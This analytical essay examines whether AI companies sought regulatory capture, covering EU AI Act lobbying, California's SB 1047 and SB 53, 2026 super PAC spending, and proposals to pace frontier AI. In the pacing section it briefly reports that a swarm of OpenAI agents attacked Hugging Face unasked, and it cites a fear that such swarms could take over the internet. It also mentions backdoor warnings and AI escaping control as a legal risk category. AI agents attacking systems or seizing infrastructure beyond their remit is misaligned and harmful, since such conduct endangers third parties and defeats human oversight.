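OpenAI's own lobbying is easier to examine because European officials had to release records of it. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses those records to compare the company's public statements with its requests about the EU's AI Act. The draft act placed strict duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper that discussed GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

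The paper made several more specific requests:

- Officials should drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should not count as high-risk.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

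The last request has a sensible safety argument behind it, and the second is at least reasonable, but the first would have exempted OpenAI's main products from the act's strictest duties. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that officials had invited its comments and that it still supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

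OpenAI might have changed its mind in the eight months between the requests and Altman's testimony. But in May 2023, while touring the world calling for regulation, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days. His two positions are less contradictory than they look, because American licensing would have applied mostly to more powerful models that OpenAI had yet to build, while the European rules would have applied to what it was already selling.

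This is evidence that OpenAI attempted regulatory capture by weakening the rules, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and officials may have found the argument convincing. Perrigo notes that Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. A large company can therefore push costs onto smaller ones by lobbying to loosen a rule as well as by lobbying to tighten it.

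Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts were mainly concerned that industry would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities, and they worried less about entry barriers.

### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first American bill to seriously test the argument about frontier models. Its sponsors, the outside groups that helped write and promote it, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Developers would not have needed a licence or other permission from the state to train and release a model, but they would have had duties before, during and after training.

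In its final form, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. No model that companies had released by then was known to have used that much computing power. Because of the cost condition, the bill would not have reached models with smaller training budgets as computing got cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $120 million one year and $60 million two years later, the bill would have covered a model trained at that scale in the first year but not one trained two years later. A threshold based on computing power alone would have covered both, which is how Ball expects such laws to reach smaller firms over time. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million could have changed only with inflation.

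SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted version. The developer would also have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down fully, and test before release whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year.

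The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. Courts could also award damages.

Companies often fine-tune existing models, meaning they train them further for their own purposes. Under the final bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that the modified version did not cause critical harm.

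### The case that it would hurt start-ups and open models

Few start-ups would have had to write safety plans, because hardly any could spend $100 million on one model. Critics had a stronger argument that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and anyone can strip out the safeguards cheaply. If developers might be held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies, they might stop publishing their best models, and start-ups that built on free models would have to buy access from OpenAI or Google instead. Ng and LeCun opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who warned about its effect on open research.

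Wiener and the sponsors amended the bill to meet much of this objection. They limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. They added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. In August they removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it, and they replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm or imminent threat, though a court could still order a developer to stop.

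Wiener argued that developers could already be sued under ordinary negligence law if they carelessly caused a disaster, and that large laboratories had publicly promised to do most of what the bill required. This was a good answer for a company that kept its model on its own servers, but it left unclear what reasonable care meant for an open-weight developer after release. A court might have decided that thorough testing before release was enough, but Meta would have had to publish its model before finding out. The critics were therefore right that the bill left open-weight developers with more legal risk than closed ones, at least above the threshold, though nobody showed that the risk was large enough to stop them from publishing.

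### Who supported it and who didn't

| Company or person | Position in 2024 | Main argument or interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules and said the bill would slow innovation |
| Google | Opposed | Said it would make California a worse place to develop AI |
| Meta | Opposed | Feared liability for open-weight models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Invests in AI start-ups |
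| Anthropic | Qualified support after the August amendments | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI | Supported | Had long favoured regulating AI as a potential public danger |

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, also opposed the bill. So did eight of California's members of Congress, an unusual intervention in a state bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers were lobbying against it.

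Anthropic was the supporter with the most obvious influence on the bill's text. In July it declined to support the bill as written and asked for changes. The August amendments made many of them, including removing the new agency and delaying most penalties until harm had occurred or was imminent. An incumbent thus shaped the bill in its own interest, but mostly by weakening it, and the changes helped its competitors just as much.

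### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 opponents accused Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI models and sells tools to make them safer, while his organisation's political arm was sponsoring a bill that would have required safety tests and independent audits. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported the connection and argued that he could profit if the bill passed.

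Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and staying on as an unpaid adviser. He said he wanted to leave no doubt about his motives, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their investments. His point about their interests was fair, although they had no obligation to divest and a fund can't easily sell its stakes in start-ups.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest while he held shares in Gray Swan, and he should have dealt with it before the bill reached its final stages. But the conflict is not evidence that incumbents were behind the bill, because Gray Swan was a new company that wanted AI developers as customers and would have gained from a cost imposed on them. Hendrycks also advised Musk's xAI, which fits the capture charge slightly better, but he took a salary of one dollar and no shares, so his pay is unlikely to explain his support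 for AI regulation.

### The veto

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, a threshold meant to protect newcomers. Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law also by Wiener.

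The companies' positions on SB 1047 are strong evidence against the claim that incumbents in general wanted the bill. Google and Meta could have paid for audits and safety staff more easily than anyone else, so they were best placed to profit if the bill raised rivals' costs, but they opposed it. Anthropic and xAI supported it, even though they were much smaller and a fixed compliance cost would have taken a larger share of their budgets.

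A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. Anthropic already had a written safety policy, so the bill might have cost it little while forcing others to catch up. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by then and still opposed the bill, while xAI had not published one, and its owner supported the bill. Perhaps OpenAI would have welcomed a federal licence that it had helped to design, as Andreessen suspected in 2023, but it opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen's firm.

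The companies' opposition also does not prove that the bill was good, or that their lobbying caused the veto. Newsom heard objections from academics and from members of his own party in Congress as well, and the reason he gave for the veto was not the one the companies had stressed most. Because he vetoed the bill, the claim that it would help incumbents was never tested in the market.

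## The charges against Anthropic and AI safety nonprofits, 2025–2026

In 2023 critics had accused several AI companies and a loose group of academics. By October 2025 the most prominent accuser was David Sacks, a White House official, who targeted only Anthropic. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Sacks accused the company of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Pietsch reports that he also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

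Clark had just published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, about why AI worried him. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his view that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its builders do not fully understand it. Albergotti, a technology editor, thought that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which supports that judgement. This is evidence only against the claim that the fear is a sales tactic, because sincere people can still back a rule that protects their company.

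Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic helped SB 53, but it was hardly the main force behind the "frenzy" of state regulation. Nonprofits sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it only days before the legislature passed it. Anthropic had also declined to support an earlier bill, SB 1047, until legislators weakened it.

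### OpenAI's search for Musk's money

Four days before Sacks's post, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owned a competitor, xAI, was suing the company. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding some of the groups opposing its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and it subpoenaed several of them, including the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

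OpenAI suspected Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. Calvin answered that Musk was not, and Encode refused to hand over its private communications. Asking about Musk's money was reasonable in a lawsuit he had brought, but OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with that lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

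Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, but that was in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. The subpoenas are not known to have revealed any payment from him to Encode. A broad subpoena also resembles a fixed compliance cost, because a group with a handful of staff needs a lawyer to answer it just as a large company would.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Much clearer evidence about money came from the congressional elections of November 2026. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describe their donors and spending:

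| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation, with one national set of rules overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also among the largest | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, millions to an associated nonprofit |
| Largest contest: Alex Bores, New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

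Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, a little less than Stan's figures imply. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

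By the end of the campaign, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

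The industry gave more than these groups spent on races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money as well as its opponents', so it does not measure how much the industry spent against regulation.

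Anthropic's gifts are the best support so far for the funding charge. A leading AI company and its chief executive were both giving money to an organisation that campaigned for AI rules. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but this matters less than it seems to, because a gift that covers other expenses can free other donors' money for campaigns. On the other hand, Public First started months after Leading the Future, to oppose it, and many safety groups had been campaigning long before either existed.

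The donors who wanted lighter rules had at least as much at stake, so voters who distrusted industry money had reason to distrust both networks. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and Brockman helps to run one. If their spending had led Congress to override state safety laws without adequate federal replacements, it would have been a good candidate for regulatory capture that weakens rules.

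### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 the charge spread from Anthropic to OpenAI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reportedly performed about as well as leading American ones. Dean Ball, who had warned in 2025 that AI regulation could eventually reach smaller firms, now worked for OpenAI. According to *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026), he wrote a long post calling open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and arguing that they discourage companies from investing in AI.

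Ball expected the Trump administration to see Chinese models as a threat. He wrote that it would not need to ban them, because it could warn that they might contain hidden backdoors and so create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Dellinger took this as advice to frighten customers whether or not the backdoors existed. But Ball also said he might personally be fine with publishing the weights of a model as risky as Kimi K3. It is unclear how much he was recommending the tactic rather than predicting it.

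Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". He made a similar accusation against Anthropic on a podcast. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using its models' answers to train their own. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, a report by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), quotes him as saying that labelling such models tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. US developers, including the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, had built on an earlier Kimi model.

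A false warning about backdoors would let the closed labs raise their rivals' costs at no expense to themselves, because customers such as banks and hospitals would have to investigate the open models or avoid them. A true warning would also help the closed labs, but it would protect customers. Whether anyone has found a backdoor is therefore the important question, and Ball's post did not depend on the answer.

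The closed labs had a strong commercial reason to want restrictions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists one open model that scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30 percent as much. But that motive and one employee's post don't show that OpenAI asked for a warning or that Anthropic wanted a ban.

The companies on the other side had interests too. Su (2026) reports in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 others signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models as well as to the closed labs. Sacks reportedly held nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI. The government had reportedly considered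 requiring Chinese labs to get licences to operate in the United States and making American companies answerable for risks from the Chinese models they hosted. Mozilla, which advocates open software, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Amodei's claim about smaller companies

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes in detail Amodei's own reply, which dealt mostly with regulation. He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies while "advantaging smaller competitors". Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue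 or small training budgets, or applied only to the most capable models.

Anthropic's positions on particular bills mostly bear him out:

- SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support.
- SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic endorsed it.
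- While New York's legislature was considering the RAISE Act in June 2025, Clark criticised the bill partly because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsors answered that it did not apply to small companies.
- Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. That position would have left Anthropic exposed to more regulation, though it would have left smaller companies exposed as well.

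The claim is weaker for a competitor just large enough to fall under the rules. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. If compliance cost every covered company a hypothetical $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.015 percent of its revenue, while a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 2 percent. So the rules favour very small companies over Anthropic, but they favour Anthropic over medium-sized companies, which are more likely to threaten it soon.

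Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues to be tested and approved, and that China would not impose the same delays on its companies. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to wait for an official's permission, though his objection is a serious one against any system of pre-market approval, as the history of drug and reactor licensing shows.

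Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably comply more easily, but said the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison shows that safety regulation and vigorous competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which newcomers need enormous computing power to compete. Amodei accepted that this need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power, and said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

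### Why slowing down together changed the argument

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, a proposal that none of those bills had contained. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

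Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

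The second step, an agreement to slow down, resembles a cartel because it reduces competition directly. With a disclosure rule, which makes each company publish or test something, any loss of competition is a side effect. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, and neither gains customers because the other always keeps up. Even if AI were perfectly safe, both would profit from agreeing to halve that spending. Each would save $5 billion a year, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

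Critics can cite Amodei's own essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason why companies could be careful, but members of a cartel also want to keep everyone's commercial position intact. The problem he describes is real, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. DuPont faced much the same difficulty in giving up CFCs, and it too needed a rule that bound its competitors.

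American antitrust law does not readily make exceptions for safety. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed with each other to limit progress would risk losing in court for the same reason, even with good evidence of danger, unless Congress changed the law.

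Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on whom it slows. Mozilla reports that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If only the leaders halved their speed, a competitor four months behind would catch up in eight months. If everyone halved their speed, the competitor would never catch up, and it would need eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' current level. Much of the argument about Amodei's motives would be easier to settle if he had to choose between these two designs.

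### The antitrust exemption and its critics

Some senators had been working on an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The effort involved Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The scope of an exemption matters more than its existence. Letting companies exchange reports of dangerous incidents would reduce competition very little, but letting them agree on when to release models or how much computing power to use would permit the conduct that makes pacing look like a cartel. A careful exemption would also keep the ban on discussing prices and customers, since no safety plan requires those discussions.

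Sacks wrote that the companies should stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson quotes him in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He adds that Amodei wanted Washington to "mediate or at least enable" discussions between companies, for antitrust reasons. To Erickson, this shows that Amodei knew the discussions would otherwise be illegal. It probably does, but a company that publicly asks for a change in the law is behaving better than one that colludes in secret. The request shows that an agreement could restrain trade, but not whether the public would gain from it.

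Erickson's best argument is that the essay omits product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb, while liability grows with the damage and would weigh on Anthropic most. This is a good reason to want liability rules as well as audits, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic is avoiding such rules, because the changes it sought to SB 1047 in 2024 kept penalties for developers whose models caused harm.

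Erickson also writes that the people who own Anthropic finance the movement to regulate it. He names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have both invested in Anthropic and given heavily to AI safety groups. (Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, though Erickson credits Moskovitz.) The overlap is real, and the groups should disclose it. But strict regulation could easily reduce the value of Anthropic shares, so owning them does not show what an investor hopes to gain. Erickson's example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, which is weak evidence that Anthropic's investors directed an attack on the company.

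Some of the same groups soon asked for rules that Anthropic could not control. On September 16, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and many others signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, to require independent audits and to preserve the states' power to go further. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped found Public First, so Anthropic was financing an ally of the groups behind the letter. That relationship fits the alliance charge fairly well, but it does not fit the claim that Anthropic dictates what its allies say, since the groups told senators that AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

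Critics who favoured regulation made a different complaint. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make its competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also calls the plan self-regulation, which is somewhat unfair because Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. His point about the burden on competitors is stronger, because a company that already follows a rule has the least to change when the rule becomes mandatory.

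Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work in the same office will eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators who earn as much will depend on the industry's money. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can work inside banks because the law places them there.

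Anthropic answered part of this in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had given this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. That freedom to publish is a real protection, but METR still needed Anthropic's permission to work there, and only a legal requirement would remove that weakness.

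*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but also suggests how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation and that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could set the limits itself, which may be the best reply to both the critics and Amodei. If a statute limited how fast every frontier developer could go, the companies would not have to agree on anything and would need no exemption. They would still lobby over where the limit was set, as the meat packers did over who paid for inspection.

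Amodei moved closer to that position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This plan would restrain Anthropic more than the disclosure laws the company supported in 2025, but it would also give whoever wrote the speed limits much more influence over competition.

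### The White House pledge and OpenAI's capability limits

The government's first response was much weaker. On September 29, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at a White House lunch. Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, writes that the pledge encourages companies to control their models during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said was each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the pledge.

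Görgen, a severe critic of the pledge, says that it turned self-regulation into state policy. The pledge is hard to see as a barrier to newcomers, because it imposes no legal duty on anyone. If companies used it to prevent binding rules, "weakening capture" would describe it better. But the day before the lunch, Amodei brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, so at least one signatory was still asking for a law.

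A private body could affect newcomers more. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting to create a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they planned to launch by early 2027. Altman told employees that the labs would have to do this without the government. Salop and Scheffman warned that dominant firms can use product standards to raise their rivals' costs, and three leading companies would be writing these standards. Smaller companies would have little to fear if the standards stayed voluntary, but much more if large customers or regulators began to demand them.

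On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would rise over time. The main proposals would treat newcomers quite differently:

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Who would set the limit | Could newcomers catch up? |
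|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coordination between companies, September | Frontier companies in democratic countries | The companies, with government support | Yes, if companies behind the frontier can go faster than the leaders |
| An antitrust exemption | Nobody, until companies made an agreement | The companies that made it | It would depend on the agreement |
| White House pledge, September | Signatories, but only morally | Nobody; it does not limit capability | Yes, as far as the pledge is concerned |
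| Amodei's outline for legislation, November | Frontier developers, by law | Congress, or an agency it chose | Yes, unless the speed limits also covered companies behind the frontier |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Labs that agreed to them | The labs, by agreement | Yes, up to the current limit; after that they would need the same safeguards |

A capability ceiling is better for newcomers than a limit on how fast every company can advance, because the leaders have to stop at the ceiling while others catch up. But the proof of safety required to go past it could also become a barrier. If established labs decided what counted as adequate safeguards, they would be judging their competitors' applications, and a new company might have to meet a standard designed around another company's methods.

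The limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in a text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in two, its perplexity would be 2. The measure is precise and cheap to calculate, and a small company could calculate it as easily as a large one.

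Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

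If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could leave the danger largely uncontrolled and move competition to reinforcement learning, where the companies with the most computing power would probably keep an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in the choice of measure, since each would gain from one that made its own models look less advanced. That is a good reason for someone other than the labs to choose the measure.

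## Frontier AI laws after enactment: California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Laws in California and the European Union already governed the models AI companies were releasing while the companies argued about limits on future ones. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53, the narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, whose first duties begin on January 1, 2027. Some of the critics' predictions can now be checked, although there is still little evidence.

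### The duties of large and small developers under SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that train a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has much heavier duties.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped control. Developers must follow their frameworks, review them every year, and publish a summary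 of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

A smaller frontier developer has a model above the computing threshold but no more than $500 million in revenue. It doesn't need a safety framework or risk summaries, but it must still do four things:

- With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a short report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.
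- It must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
- It must not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and it must tell them about this right.

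The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish its report would not be fined, though an employee could sue it for retaliation. A start-up whose models all fall below 10²⁶ operations has none of these duties.

Training a model above the threshold is expensive in itself. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Newer chips would reduce that figure, but a company that can afford anything close to it can afford to write the short report. The price of computing power must keep far more newcomers out of this market than SB 53 does.

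SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuning, because it has no equivalent of SB 1047's $10 million threshold. A model's total computing power under the law includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a start-up does not become one by lightly fine-tuning a large open model. The law firm Cooley is more cautious in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definition covers them.

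SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but it burdens their developers much less than SB 1047 would have. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down or to take reasonable care that modified copies do no harm. Its provision on securing model weights covers only unreleased weights.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to raising rivals' costs, because each large developer writes its own framework. Anthropic cannot use the law to make a competitor adopt Anthropic's methods. The main exception is that every framework must explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which the biggest labs will probably have the most influence over.

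### How legislators weakened the bill

The nonprofits Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI lobbied against the bill. PYMNTS quotes the company's argument that Chinese firms would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". OpenAI also wanted California to treat companies that take part in federal or European safety arrangements as complying with state rules.

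In August 2025 an Assembly committee removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The blogger nomadsvagabonds observes in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that these changes made several of OpenAI's complaints about regulatory burden obsolete. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

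Removing the audits spared the largest companies a cost they could easily have paid. Raising the revenue threshold helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which a fixed compliance cost would have affected more. An incumbent trying to burden smaller rivals would have wanted the lower threshold. If industry lobbying caused these changes, they are better evidence of regulatory capture that weakens rules than of a plot to keep competitors out.

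Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes. The final text protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

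Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, after the committee had changed it. Newsom signed it on September 29 but later said that it "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI has ties to Anthropic through Public First, but it wanted Congress to adopt stricter rules than those Anthropic had endorsed.

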